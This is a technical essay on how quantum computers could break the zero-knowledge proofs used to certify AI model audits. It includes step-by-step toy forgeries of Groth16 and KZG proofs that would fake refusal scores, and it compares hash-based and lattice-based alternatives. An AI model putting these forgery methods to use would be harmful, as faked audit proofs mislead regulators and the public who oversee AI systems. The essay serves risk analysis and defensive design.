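For an honest prover, D carries the private part of the computation, including the weights. The setup publishes building blocks for the private part, already divided by δ, and building blocks for the public part, already divided by γ. A prover can add these blocks together but cannot divide by δ or γ, so it cannot use public blocks as private ones. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer can satisfy the equation only by combining the private blocks in the proportions given by a genuine run of the circuit.

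A forger ignores the circuit altogether.

1. Copy A = αG and B = βQ from the public parameters. Then ab = αβ, those terms cancel, and the forger only has to make γx + δd equal zero.
2. Find the ratio k = γ/δ. Since γQ = k(δQ), this is one discrete logarithm between two published points, and it is the only step that needs a quantum computer.
3. Write down any public inputs, compute X exactly as the checker would, and set D = −kX. Now d = −(γ/δ)x, so γx + δd = 0 and the checker accepts.

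Suppose a toy group has 101 points, with γ = 5 and δ = 20. The ratio k is 1/4, which is 76 modulo 101 because 4 × 76 = 304 = 3 × 101 + 1. Suppose also that the claim "1,000 refusals out of 1,000" gives X = 30G. The forger computes D = −76X = 43G. The checker's equation requires 5 × 30 + 20 × 43 to be zero modulo 101. The sum is 1,010, which is 10 × 101, so the check passes. The forger never learned γ, δ or the number 30, since the point X can be multiplied by −76 without knowing them.

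The same k works for every score, every commitment and every model that uses the circuit. The forger could prove a perfect score for a model that does not exist. A rival could forge a proof that an honest developer's committed model refused only 100 requests. Two accepted proofs of different scores for the same C would show that someone can forge proofs, but not which of the two is fake.

Rejecting any proof in which A is αG would not stop a forger, because anyone can disguise a proof that passes the check. For random numbers s and t, the points A/s, sB + stδQ and D + tA pass the check whenever A, B and D do. These new points are as random as those in an honest proof, so no test on the file can tell a disguised forgery from an honest proof.

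Forgery is possible by design, because a proof is zero-knowledge only if someone could fake it without the weights. The faker guesses the coin tosses in the two-network example and uses the setup secrets in Groth16, so Groth16 is sound only if nobody has those secrets.

The points γQ and δQ lie in the second group, where each coordinate is a pair of numbers, which makes the quantum computation larger. A forger can often avoid this by working in the first group. Widely used software such as snarkjs, one of the two proof tools that ZKMLOps runs, sets γ = 1, and the proving parameters also include δG in the first group. The forger can find δ by computing one discrete logarithm from δG, and k is then 1/δ.

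This attack does not break the SHA-256 commitment C. A developer who forges a score still cannot open C to a better model, so a court can expose the fraud by ordering the developer to reveal r and W under seal.

### Opening a KZG commitment to any value

ZKMLOps uses KZG for its main example, and ZKAudit can use it too. KZG, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, is a commitment scheme for polynomials. To commit to a polynomial p, the prover uses the published powers of τ to compute the single point F = p(τ)G. Later the prover can show that p(z) = y for any input z without revealing the rest of p.

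The method relies on a fact from school algebra, that p(X) − y is divisible by X − z exactly when p(z) = y. The prover computes the quotient q(X) = (p(X) − y)/(X − z) and sends the point P = q(τ)G. The checker accepts if

e(F − yG, Q) = e(P, τQ − zQ),

which compares p(τ) − y with q(τ)(τ − z). If y is wrong, the division leaves a remainder, and a prover who does not know τ cannot make up for it.

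A forger who knows τ has no need for polynomial division. For any false value y′, the forger computes

P = (F − y′G)/(τ − z),

where dividing by τ − z means multiplying the point by the inverse of that number. The checker's equation then holds automatically. For example, let τ = 10 and p(X) = 3X + 2, again modulo 101, so that F = 32G. The true value at z = 4 is 14. To claim 50 instead, the forger sends P = ((32 − 50)/6)G = −3G, and the check passes because −3 × 6 = −18 = 32 − 50. The forger needs only the point F for this and could have picked it at random, with no polynomial behind it.

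PLONK and the KZG version of Halo2, the proof system behind both ZKAudit and the bank example, build a full proof from such openings. The prover commits to polynomials that describe the model's run, a hash function determines z, and the prover opens each polynomial at z. The checker tests whether the opened values satisfy the circuit's equation. A forger who knows τ waits for z, chooses values that satisfy the equation for the desired score, and opens the commitments to those values.

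KZG parameters are universal, so a single ceremony can serve any circuit up to a maximum size. An attacker who computed one discrete logarithm could therefore forge proofs for every audit that relied on the ceremony. With Groth16, the attacker would have to run the quantum computer again for each circuit.

### Systems without pairings or a trusted setup

Four of the six systems in the table need neither pairings nor a ceremony, and ZKAudit can also do without them. This removes the danger of a dishonest setup but not the quantum one. Hyrax, for example, is a Pedersen commitment to a whole row of numbers m₁, m₂, … at once:

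R = m₁g₁ + m₂g₂ + … + ρh,

where g₁, g₂, … and h are fixed public points and ρ is random.

The Pedersen trick from the previous section works here too. Once a quantum computer finds the number t for which g₁ = th, a forger can add any amount Δ to m₁ and subtract tΔ from ρ, and R stays the same. Changing one entry is enough to change the value the prover reports for the whole row, so one discrete logarithm again lets the forger prove false results. The public points are fixed, so the forger has to run the quantum computation only once. Babbush and colleagues list Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs, a proof system built on inner-product arguments, among the targets of on-setup attacks.

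zkLLM, zkLLMPoT and PANDA are weaker than the running example in one respect, because they also commit to the weights in this way. If a quantum computer broke that commitment, the developer could open it to a different model, which a SHA-256 commitment would still prevent. NanoZK identifies the model by a hash, so its proofs could be forged but the model's identity would stay fixed.

### Why Shor's algorithm finds discrete logarithms

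Each of these forgeries requires computing the number k from a published point P = kG. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer can do this efficiently. His method builds a function that repeats in a pattern determined by k, then measures the pattern. Testing all values of k at once would not reveal the right one, because measuring a quantum state yields only one random outcome.

The function is f(a, b) = aG + bP. Because P = kG, it equals (a + bk)G, so raising a by k and lowering b by 1 leaves the result unchanged. The quantum algorithm works as follows, on a group with n points.

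1. Put two registers, a and b, into a superposition of all their possible values, and compute f(a, b) into a third register.
2. Measure the third register. This gives some random point cG and leaves the first two registers in a superposition of only those pairs with a + bk = c. Reading out one of these pairs would be useless, because c is unknown.
3. Apply a quantum Fourier transform, which converts a repeating pattern into its frequencies. The probability of then measuring a pair (u, v) depends on a sum of n arrows, one for each value of b, in which each arrow is turned from the last by (v − uk)/n of a full circle. If v = uk modulo n, all the arrows point the same way and add up. Otherwise they spread evenly around the circle and cancel out.
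4. Measure u and v. Only pairs with v = uk can appear, so an ordinary computer finishes the job by computing k = v/u.

If n = 101 and k = 7, the machine might return u = 20 and v = 39. The inverse of 20 modulo 101 is 96, and 39 × 96 = 3,744, which leaves a remainder of 7, the value of k, when divided by 101. Real designs use registers whose size is a power of two, so the cancellation is slightly imperfect and the last step needs a little more arithmetic.

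Almost all the work lies in computing f on a superposition, with little needed for the Fourier transform. Computing f means adding points on the curve with circuits that must preserve the superposition throughout. A larger curve adds little protection, because the work of the quantum attack grows only polynomially with the length of the numbers, while an attack using an ordinary computer becomes exponentially harder.

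### How large a quantum computer would it take?

Engineers measure the resources a quantum attack needs in logical qubits, which are error-corrected qubits each made up of hundreds of physical ones, and in Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1. Toffoli gates are slow and resource-intensive under error correction, and they largely determine the running time. Babbush and colleagues report two circuits for the 256-bit curve secp256k1. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates.

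The totals come from multiplying the gates needed to add two points by the number of additions. Since a and b have 256 bits each, the algorithm performs 512 conditional additions. Babbush and colleagues merge these into 32 groups of 16, with one addition per group. They replace one group with a table lookup and leave three to ordinary computation afterwards, so 28 additions remain. In the circuit with fewer qubits, each addition takes up to 2.7 million Toffoli gates, plus about 0.2 million to look up precomputed points. The 28 additions therefore take up to about 81 million gates, within the stated limit of 90 million.

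Earlier designs kept either the number of qubits or the number of gates low, but not both. According to the same paper, one needed only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, while another needed about 200 million gates but over twice as many logical qubits, or about 9 million physical ones.

The number of physical qubits needed depends on the hardware. For superconducting chips, Babbush and colleagues assume that one operation in a thousand goes wrong and that each qubit connects to four neighbours on a flat grid, both in line with processors Google has already demonstrated. They estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes this as roughly a 20-fold reduction. Running 70 million gates takes about 18 minutes, and 90 million about 23,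 if the control electronics react in 10 microseconds and each gate takes 15 microseconds.

More ambitious hardware could reduce the number to around 100,000 qubits. It would need seven connections per qubit, some of them over long distances, and nobody had demonstrated this on a superconducting chip when the paper appeared.

Basic operations take about 100 to 1,000 times longer on machines that use neutral atoms as qubits. To finish in about nine minutes, such a machine would need 2.5 million physical qubits just to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume. It would need far fewer if it ran slowly. Multiplying Google's 18 to 23 minutes by 100 to 1,000 gives a very rough range of one day to two weeks.

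For Bitcoin, this difference in speed is crucial, because a thief redirecting a payment must find the key before the network records the transaction, typically within about ten minutes. Someone forging audit proofs has no such deadline, because the setup parameters have been public for years and nobody can withdraw them from old records. A machine that takes two weeks is therefore as useful to the forger as one that takes 20 minutes.

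Google calculated these figures for secp256k1, which no AI audit system in the table uses. Babbush and colleagues have made no rigorous estimate for other curves, but they expect an attack on the Pasta curves, the family NanoZK uses, to need similar resources, and an attack on BN254 to need only moderately more. BLS12-381, which zkLLMPoT uses, has 381-bit coordinates, so some of the quantum registers grow by half. At Google's rate of about 4.5 logical qubits per bit, that suggests a total of around 1,700 logical qubits. The number of point additions stays about the same, because the group still has only about 2^255 elements, but each addition takes more gates. If the gates needed for multiplication grow with the square of the coordinate length, the total gate count roughly doubles. Babbush and colleagues still expect the first quantum computers able to break cryptography to break this curve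 too, so choosing it over BN254 would delay a quantum attack very little.

No such machine existed in April 2026, when Babbush and colleagues published the current version of their paper. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 physical qubits, and the estimate calls for nearly 5,000 times as many. That ratio is a poor guide to the time remaining because, they argue, progress comes in jumps as engineers solve problems such as linking many chips together, and a team that has solved them all could scale up quickly. They warn against waiting for a public demonstration on a small curve, since a machine that breaks a 32-bit key may come only shortly before one that breaks a 256-bit key.

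### Google's own Groth16 proof

Google did not publish its two circuits, because they would help an attacker. Instead, it released a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits exist, to support its resource estimates. The proof closely resembles the audit in the running example, but it hides a quantum circuit instead of the weights.

Google committed to each circuit by publishing its SHA-256 hash. It then proved that the circuit with that hash stays within stated limits on qubits and gates, and that it adds points on secp256k1 correctly for 9,024 test inputs. A hash function generates the inputs from the circuit, so Google could not choose easy ones. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass all the tests with probability at most 0.99^9,024, or about 2^-130. This probability has to be so small because, as with any use of the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, a cheat could keep retrying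 in private. Errors on fewer than 1% of inputs do not matter, since they make Shor's algorithm fail at most 1% of the time.

To produce the proof, Google ran the test program on SP1, a simulated processor that generates a proof of everything it executes. SP1 splits the run into pieces of about four million instructions, makes a hash-based STARK for each piece and compresses these into a single STARK. SP1's STARKs are not zero-knowledge and might have leaked details of the circuit, so Google wrapped the final combined STARK in a Groth16 proof, which is zero-knowledge and very short.

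The wrapping also removed the STARK's resistance to quantum attack, because a reader checks only the outer Groth16 proof. A machine of the kind the paper describes could compute the ratio k for SP1's wrapping circuit. Its owner could then forge a proof of having a circuit that breaks secp256k1 with 50 logical qubits. SP1 uses the same wrapping circuit for every program, so the same k would let the owner forge proofs about other programs, including any AI audit run on that version of SP1. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge the "practical irony" and reply that the proof is sound today because no such computer exists.

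That reply will satisfy later readers only if they can date the file. Google deposited it in Zenodo, a public archive, which may help. Readers will also need to know exactly what Google hashed. The circuits did not change between the first and second versions of the paper, but the published hashes did, because Google switched from hashing the program's internal representation of each circuit to hashing the circuit file. Without that explanation, the two versions would appear to describe different circuits.

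## What would old proofs and commitments reveal about the weights?

Someone who can forge pairing-based proofs still cannot extract the weights from old ones, if the prover correctly mixed in fresh random numbers. Published commitments are usually just as safe, although some designs let anyone confirm a guess about which model the developer committed to. Encrypted weights are at far greater risk, because a ciphertext contains the whole model.

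The Groth16 forgery showed that anyone with the setup secrets but no model can make files that look exactly like honest proofs. An honest proof therefore cannot contain usable information about the weights W, because a file made without W would have to contain it too.

### Perfect, statistical and computational zero-knowledge

Cryptographers call a program that makes such files a simulator. It receives the statement and the setup secrets, but not the weights. To measure how good its imitations are, they consider every possible distinguisher, meaning a procedure that examines a file and guesses whether it is real or simulated. A distinguisher's advantage is

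|P(it answers "real" for a real proof) − P(it answers "real" for a simulated proof)|.

- Zero-knowledge is **perfect** if the advantage is exactly zero for every distinguisher, even one with unlimited computing power.
- It is **statistical** if the advantage is negligible, say at most 2^-128, again for every distinguisher.
- It is **computational** if the advantage is negligible only for distinguishers with a feasible amount of computing power.

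Perfect and statistical security differ little in practice. The small advantages an attacker gets from each proof at most add up, so someone who collected a billion proofs would have an advantage of no more than about 2^-98.

A proof that is only computationally zero-knowledge can later reveal all the weights. Suppose a proof includes the weights W, encrypted under an elliptic-curve key. It can count as zero-knowledge in 2026 because nobody can distinguish it from a simulated proof that encrypts zeros instead. A quantum computer could later decrypt the real proof's ciphertext and recover W.

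For years nobody knew whether non-interactive proofs of general statements could have more than computational zero-knowledge. Groth, Ostrovsky and Sahai eventually showed that they could have perfect zero-knowledge, as the cryptographers Abe and Fehr recount.

### Why a stored Groth16 proof reveals nothing more

Groth16 has perfect zero-knowledge, and the proof of this takes only a few lines. The checker's equation, in terms of the hidden numbers behind the points, is ab = αβ + γx + δd. An honest prover computes

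a = α + u + sδ and b = β + v + tδ,

where u and v depend on the weights, and s and t are fresh random numbers. As s runs through all its possible values, sδ takes every value exactly once, so a is uniformly random whatever u is. The same holds for b. Once a and b are fixed, the equation leaves only one possible d.

The simulator picks a and b at random and solves the equation for d. *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* shows that this gives simulated proofs the same distribution as real ones. The paper's definition of zero knowledge gives the distinguisher the setup secrets, so it covers an attacker who recovers them with a quantum computer.

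In the toy group with 101 points, δ is again 20, and α is 9. A future attacker has computed every discrete logarithm involved and knows that a stored proof has a = 50. Two models are consistent with the public statement, one with u = 30 and the other with u = 64. The first would have produced this proof if s was 46, because 9 + 30 + 20 × 46 = 959, which is 50 modulo 101, and the second would have produced it if s was 14. Both values of s were equally likely, so the attacker has learned nothing about which model produced the proof.

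Babbush and Neven rely on the same property, since even a quantum computer could not extract Google's attack circuits from the published Groth16 proof.

The theorem assumes an honest setup. If a dishonest organiser chose δ = 0, the terms sδ and tδ would vanish and the proof would expose u and v to anyone who could compute discrete logarithms. The developer can easily spot that trick, since δQ would be the zero point. More generally, *Subversion-zero-knowledge SNARKs* (Fuchsbauer, 2017) shows that the most efficient SNARKs of the time either stay zero-knowledge under maliciously chosen parameters or can be modified to do so, though this result needs a hardness assumption.

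The theorem also assumes that s and t are truly random. Real software usually stretches a short random seed, often 256 bits, into as many numbers as it needs. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed, so in practice the guarantee is only computational. Shor's algorithm does not help with this search. The best general quantum method, Grover's algorithm, takes about the square root of the number of possible seeds, or 2^128 steps for a 256-bit seed. Using the same s in two proofs would be much worse, because subtracting one a from the other would cancel s and leave the difference between two values of u.

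### What the commitments reveal

A Pedersen commitment C = mG + rJ still hides m even after the cryptography is broken, because C fits every possible m equally well. In Hyrax, a single random number ρ hides a whole row of weights in the same way. One number is enough because the commitment to the row is a single point, and adding ρh makes every point equally likely.

Without the random term, the protection is much weaker. Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg mention the simpler commitment mG in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*. It hides m only while discrete logarithms are hard, and only if m is hard to guess. If m is a 16-bit weight, anyone can find it today by trying all 65,536 possible values.

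The basic KZG commitment, F = p(τ)G, has no random term either. Suppose the coefficients of p are the weights, so that p(X) = w₀ + w₁X + w₂X² + … Anyone with a candidate model can compute its commitment from the public parameters and compare it with F, without a quantum computer. A quantum computer could also find τ and p(τ), which gives one equation for all the weights:

w₀ + w₁τ + w₂τ² + … = p(τ).

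This leaves almost everything unknown about a model with 70 billion weights, but it can reveal every number in a short list of small ones. In the earlier toy example, τ = 10 and F = 32G, so the attacker learns that w₀ + 10w₁ = 32 modulo 101. If the weights can be any whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are 101 solutions. If they are single digits, the only solution is w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 3. On a real curve, one such equation gives about 255 bits of information, enough to determine up to 15 weights of 16 bits each. A developer who committed to the weights in batches of 15 without blinding could therefore reveal the entire model.

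Kate and colleagues offer two remedies. One adds a second, random polynomial under a separate generator, much as Pedersen commitments do, which makes the hiding unconditional. The other takes less computation and sets one of the committed values to a random number, which hides the rest if the prover reveals only the commitment. Each later opening reveals another point of the committed polynomial p, so a proof that opens p several times needs several random values.

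A plain hash H(W) lets anyone check, now or later, whether a candidate model has the weights W, and a quantum computer would help little with this. The same weakness matters more for training data. In ZKAudit, the developer publishes a separate commitment to every training example. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues specify a hiding commitment but suggest publishing hashes in practice. If those were plain hashes, anyone with an exact copy of a photograph or a medical record could check whether it was in the training set.

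The salted hash in the running example, C = H(r, W), prevents this. If r has 256 bits, even someone who holds the right weights must search for r to confirm that they match C, which takes up to 2^256 attempts on an ordinary computer or about 2^128 steps with Grover's algorithm.

A longer r could hide the weights almost unconditionally. With 512 random bits and an ideal hash function, about 2^256 values of r would lead to C for every candidate model, so unlimited computing power would not help to choose between them. SHA-256 comes close to this only if r follows the weights. It reads a file in 64-byte blocks and updates an internal state after each one. When r comes first, as in the running example, the billions of blocks after it merge many of the possible states, so some candidates have no r that leads to C. Identifying those candidates would still take an infeasible search.

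### How much information fits in a proof?

The size of a proof also sets a crude limit on what it can reveal about the weights, even without zero-knowledge. A Groth16 proof on the BLS12-381 curve consists of two 48-byte points and one 96-byte point, so it can carry at most 192 bytes, or 1,536 bits, of information. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights holds 1.12 trillion bits, about 730 million times as much. Even if a bug in the prover's software removed all the randomness, the proof could not contain more than the equivalent of 96 weights.

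The proof can carry even less, about 510 bits, because each point has about 2^255 possible values and A and B determine D.

A few hundred bits are still enough to confirm a guess, since picking one model out of a million takes only 20. If the prover left out s and t, anyone with a candidate model and the setup parameters could compute the point A that the candidate should produce, and a wrong candidate would match with a probability of about 2^-255. An attacker could use this to show that two companies sell the same model, or to authenticate a stolen copy for a buyer, but not to obtain any weights.

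The limit is also less reassuring when most of the weights are already public. Suppose a developer takes an open model with 70 billion weights and secretly edits a few of them. Describing one edit takes about 36 bits for its position and 16 for its new value, so 510 bits could describe nine edits.

The bound weakens further when a developer issues a proof for every answer. Wang reports that NanoZK's proofs for one run of a 12-layer model take up about 83 KB. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and 124 million weights, which take up about 250 MB at 16 bits each, so the proofs for about 3,000 answers would be as large as the model. At the same proof size per layer, a model with 80 layers and 70 billion weights would need about 550 KB per answer, and the total would pass the size of the model after about 250,000 answers. A busy service could produce that many in a day. The proofs may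 still leak nothing, but their size no longer rules out leaking the whole model, so the developer has to rely on the zero-knowledge property alone to keep the weights secret.

In NanoZK that guarantee is partly computational. The hashes that link the layers hide the model's intermediate results only if those results are hard to guess and the hash function behaves like a random one. Anyone can also test a candidate model against NanoZK's public hash of the weights, unless the developer includes a random string in the hash.

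A zero-knowledge proof still reveals the statement it proves. ZKAudit's proofs reveal the model's architecture, and a proof that a model gave a certain answer usually comes with that answer. A rival who collects millions of answers can train an imitation of the model on them, however strong the cryptography is.

### The danger of a ciphertext beside the proof

An encrypted copy of W must be at least as long as the weights for the developer to recover them, so its size doesn't limit what it could leak. Breaking the encryption would expose all 1.12 trillion bits, while a Groth16 proof from the same audit would still reveal nothing about the weights.

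Developers of private cryptocurrencies have already run into this difference. a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* argues that zero-knowledge SNARKs are safe from "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, even if they use elliptic curves, because they contain no confidential information to harvest. That is right for proofs with perfect or statistical zero-knowledge, but it does not necessarily protect the rest of the system. DL News' *Why privacy tech is immune to quantum threat coming for Bitcoin* reports a similar finding by researchers working with the exchange Coinbase and lists Aztec and Railgun among the immune systems. Yet *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, traces the threat to confidentiality in both systems to their encryption. In Aztec, the sender of a payment encrypts a note to the recipient using an elliptic-curve key, and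 a quantum computer may be able to read that note even though the proof reveals nothing.

The two parts can fail very differently in Zcash, another cryptocurrency that hides payments. According to *Quantum resilience*, a proposal to change its design, someone who could compute discrete logarithms could create unlimited new coins or steal existing ones, but could not use the old proofs to see who had paid whom. To learn that, they would have to attack the encrypted notes. A contributor to *Long term privacy*, a discussion on the Zcash forum, points out that senders can prevent that attack by giving the note to the recipient through a separate quantum-resistant channel and putting meaningless data where the ciphertext would go.

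### Everlasting privacy in electronic voting

Designers of online elections have worked on the same problem for about three decades. Voters want anyone to be able to check the count, but also want their votes to stay secret for life, since a later government might punish them for how they voted. Many systems, including the widely known Helios, publish each vote in encrypted form, and a quantum computer could eventually decrypt them all.

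"Everlasting privacy" means that even someone with unlimited computing power can never learn how an individual voted. *SoK* (Haines, Mosaheb and colleagues, 2023) reviews 25 voting protocols that aim for it. Most aim for a weaker version called practical everlasting privacy, which protects against a future attacker who has all the published data but did not record network traffic during the election.

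One of the approaches they favour publishes Pedersen commitments and keeps the ciphertexts private. Each voter encrypts a vote and sends it to a secret bulletin board that only the officials who count the votes can read. The board's software derives a commitment from each ciphertext and publishes only the commitment. Suppose three people vote 1, 0 and 1, with random numbers 12, 40 and 33. The public sees

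C₁ = G + 12J, C₂ = 40J, C₃ = G + 33J.

The officials announce two totals, 2 for the votes and 85 for the random blinding values, and anyone can check that C₁ + C₂ + C₃ = 2G + 85J. Each voter also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the vote is 0 or 1, so nobody can secretly vote 50 times. An attacker who later breaks the curve learns only the total, because each commitment fits either vote. Officials who could break the curve during the election could have announced a false total, but a later break would come after everyone has checked the count.

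This approach has two requirements that mathematics cannot remove. The officials must keep the ciphertexts secret for as long as the votes are sensitive, and nobody else can have recorded the votes in transit to the officials. Haines and colleagues note that public-key encryption can never be perfectly secret, so the second requirement is an assumption about what attackers have stored. They suggest encrypting the connection with a quantum-resistant scheme to make that assumption more plausible. In 2023 they still listed a fully developed, deployable system of this type as an open problem.

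An AI audit can meet these requirements more easily than an election. In the first variant of the running example, the developer already holds the weights and makes the proof itself, so it does not need to send W to anyone. The second variant gives an outsider a ciphertext that contains the entire secret, which the voting protocols try to avoid.

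## Do hash-based or lattice-based proofs give audit records a longer life?

Hash-based proofs should outlast pairing-based ones, because a hash function has no repeating pattern for Shor's algorithm to find. Most deployed versions also rely on an unproved conjecture about error-correcting codes, although their supporters often say that they assume only a good hash function. Mathematicians refuted the strongest form of that conjecture in 2025. Lattice-based proofs are smaller and should also resist quantum computers, but researchers have broken some of the assumptions behind early designs.

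### How a hash-based proof works

A STARK turns the claim "this program ran correctly" into the claim "this table of numbers fits a low-degree polynomial", then spot-checks the table. The example uses arithmetic modulo 17 and a program that squares a number three times. A real audit would involve billions of steps and a much larger field.

1. **Encode the run.** Starting from 3, the program produces 3, 9, 13 and 16. The prover finds the polynomial of degree at most 3 that takes these values at the points 1, 4, 16 and 13, which is T(X) = 6 − 4X + 2X² − X³. Each point is 4 times the one before, so the squaring rule becomes T(4X) = T(X)² at X = 1, 4 and 16. That holds exactly when (X − 1)(X − 4)(X − 16) divides T(4X) − T(X)², and the quotient then also has degree at most 3.
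2. **Commit with a Merkle tree.** The prover evaluates T and the quotient at eight other points, twice as many as it takes to determine a cubic. It hashes each value, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The root fixes the whole table. To reveal one entry later, the prover supplies one extra hash per level of the tree, and the checker recomputes the root.
3. **Test the degree.** The test, known as FRI, repeatedly halves the polynomial. The prover splits T into even and odd powers, T(X) = E(X²) + X·O(X²), where E(Y) = 6 + 2Y and O(Y) = −4 − Y. The checker picks a random number ζ, and the prover commits to a table for E + ζO. If ζ = 5, this is 3 + 14Y. A second round with ζ = 3 leaves the constant 11, which the prover simply sends.
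4. **Replace the checker with a hash.** Under the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, the prover computes each ζ, and the positions to check, by hashing everything it has committed to so far.

To catch a prover who folds dishonestly, the checker follows random positions through every round. At the points 3 and −3, the table for T contains 2 and 12. So, modulo 17, E(9) = (2 + 12)/2 = 7 and O(9) = (2 − 12)/6 = 4, and the folded table must contain 7 + 5 × 4 = 10 at the point 9. It does, since 3 + 14 × 9 is also 10.

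Spot checks work because a single error affects more than one point in the table of quotients. If the program broke its rule at any step, the division leaves a remainder, and no cubic can match the table at more than six of the eight points.

The Merkle paths make these proofs long. For a table with 2^20 entries, folded eightfold in each round, one query needs about 75 hashes of 32 bytes, or 2.4 KB. A proof with 128 queries therefore takes up about 300 KB.

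The revealed entries also depend on the secret computation. A zero-knowledge STARK masks them by adding at least as many random values to the run as the proof will reveal. Some widely used systems, including SP1, omit this step.

### What quantum search does to hash functions

Grover's algorithm cuts the search for an input that matches a given 256-bit digest from about 2^256 steps to 2^128, so a hash needs twice the output length to stay as hard to attack this way. The best quantum method for finding a collision, meaning two inputs with the same digest, takes about 2^85 steps instead of 2^128, and a 384-bit output brings that back up to about 2^128. The method needs a quantum-readable memory with about 2^85 entries, or more than a thousand trillion terabytes, so many cryptographers doubt that it would beat ordinary computers.

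A forger can also use Grover's algorithm to retry the Fiat–Shamir step until the hash produces convenient questions. Chiesa, Manohar and Spooner (2019), in *Succinct Arguments in the Quantum Random Oracle Model*, proved a limit on both attacks. If each attempt fools the checker with probability ε and the hash has λ bits, a quantum attacker who computes t hashes succeeds with probability at most about

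t²ε + t³/2^λ.

The theorem covers many hash-based proofs in practical use. It needs no hardness assumption, but it treats the hash as a perfectly random function, an idealisation called the random oracle model.

With ε = 2^-128, the first term reaches 1 after about 2^64 hashes, which the attacker must compute one after another. At Google's assumed 15 microseconds per gate, and with only 1,000 gates in sequence per hash, this would take about nine billion years. A million machines working together would finish only a thousand times sooner.

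A developer can still get the full 128 bits of security against quantum attackers, but the 300 KB proof grows to about 900 KB. The proof needs ε = 2^-256, which requires twice as many queries and a larger field, and a 384-bit hash, which makes each query 50% longer.

These estimates assume that the hash has no special weakness. SHA-256 has had more than two decades of scrutiny, but many STARKs use newer functions such as Poseidon because proving statements about them takes far less computation. A record meant to last decades is safer with an older hash such as SHA-256.

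### The proximity-gap conjecture

The number of queries needed depends on how much of a false table must be wrong. If a table differs from every low-degree polynomial in at least a fraction δ of its entries, the probability that t random queries all miss the errors is at most (1 − δ)^t.

Folding complicates this because it combines two tables, f and g, into f + ζg. A cheating prover could fill both tables with errors and hope they cancel in the combination. A proximity gap guarantees that this almost never happens. If f + ζg is close to a low-degree polynomial for more than a few values of ζ, then f and g are both close to low-degree polynomials.

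Saraf and four co-authors (2021) proved such a gap for every δ up to a limit called the Johnson bound, 1 − √ρ. The rate ρ is the fraction of the table that determines the polynomial, which is one half in the example. They conjectured that the gap continues almost to 1 − ρ, known as capacity, beyond which the guarantee cannot hold. Many engineers relied on the conjecture because it halves the number of queries. Each query adds log₂(1/ρ) bits at capacity and half that at the Johnson bound.

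| Error fraction δ at rate 1/2 | Status | Bits per query | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (capacity) | Conjectured, then refuted | 1 | 128 |
| 0.29 (Johnson bound) | Proved | 0.5 | 256 |
| 0.25 (only one polynomial can be that close) | Proved | 0.42 | 309 |

In November 2025, six papers on the subject appeared within a week, and three of them disproved versions of the conjecture. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) refuted the versions underlying FRI and three related tests, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) also gave counterexamples, but it strengthened the proven part too. Up to the Johnson bound, it cut the number of unlucky values of ζ from about n² to about n for a table of n entries, a gain of 20 bits when n is a million.

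zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* puts a price on the repair. Moving to parameters with a full proof roughly doubles proof size and checking time. Moving only as far as a weaker conjecture that the new results leave open adds 2–3%. Neither makes much difference to the prover.

No one can add queries to a proof already in an archive. A proof with 128 queries at rate 1/2 was supposed to have 128 bits of security, but only about 64 are proven, plus whatever the designers added by other means. Bitcoin's miners compute more than 2^64 hashes every second, so 64 bits would be far too few if someone found an attack that matched the bound. The refutations show that the conjecture fails close to capacity, but they do not provide such an attack. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) found strong attacks affecting the range of settings that real systems use, for codes whose entries come from a large field built on top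 of a small one.

The Ethereum Foundation, which funds development of the Ethereum blockchain, responded by asking the teams building proof systems for Ethereum to reach 100 bits of provable security first, and then 128 bits with proofs of at most 300 KB by the end of 2026 (CryptoSlate, *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*, 2025). In Brave New Coin's *ethereum shifts focus from speed to security with new 2026 deadline*, the foundation's George Kadianakis says that speed is settled and "the new question is whether they can prove soundly enough". The gap between conjectured and provable security had not closed by August. The foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) acknowledges that nearly all production hash-based SNARKs depend on proximity gaps, and that their 128-bit target "holds in full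 only if the conjectures do".

### AI and the 2026 theorems

That announcement also launched better.codes, a contest in which people use AI agents to try to improve a security bound and a computer checks every proof. The problem came from *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*, a survey by Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026).

One contestant soon went about ten wrong entries past the Johnson bound, which is roughly 76,780 for a table of 262,144 entries at rate 1/2. Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, worked out why the method succeeded and, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, extended it almost to capacity over prime fields. They solved the closely related problem of listing every low-degree polynomial near a given table, which had been stuck at the Johnson bound since the 1990s. Days later, Jeronimo (2026), in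 *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed--Solomon Codes*, proved proximity gaps over the same range.

The conjecture was refuted in 2025 and largely proved in 2026, but the results are compatible because they cover different distances from capacity. The theorems apply at any fixed distance, however small, as the table grows. *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (Kambiré, 2026) gives counterexamples only within a distance of capacity that shrinks in proportion to 1/log n as the table grows.

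The type of field matters too. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) gives a simplified proof that works if the field's characteristic, which is how many 1s must be added together to reach 0, exceeds the number of coefficients in the polynomial. Binary fields, which some proof systems use for speed, fail this condition because 1 + 1 = 0 in them.

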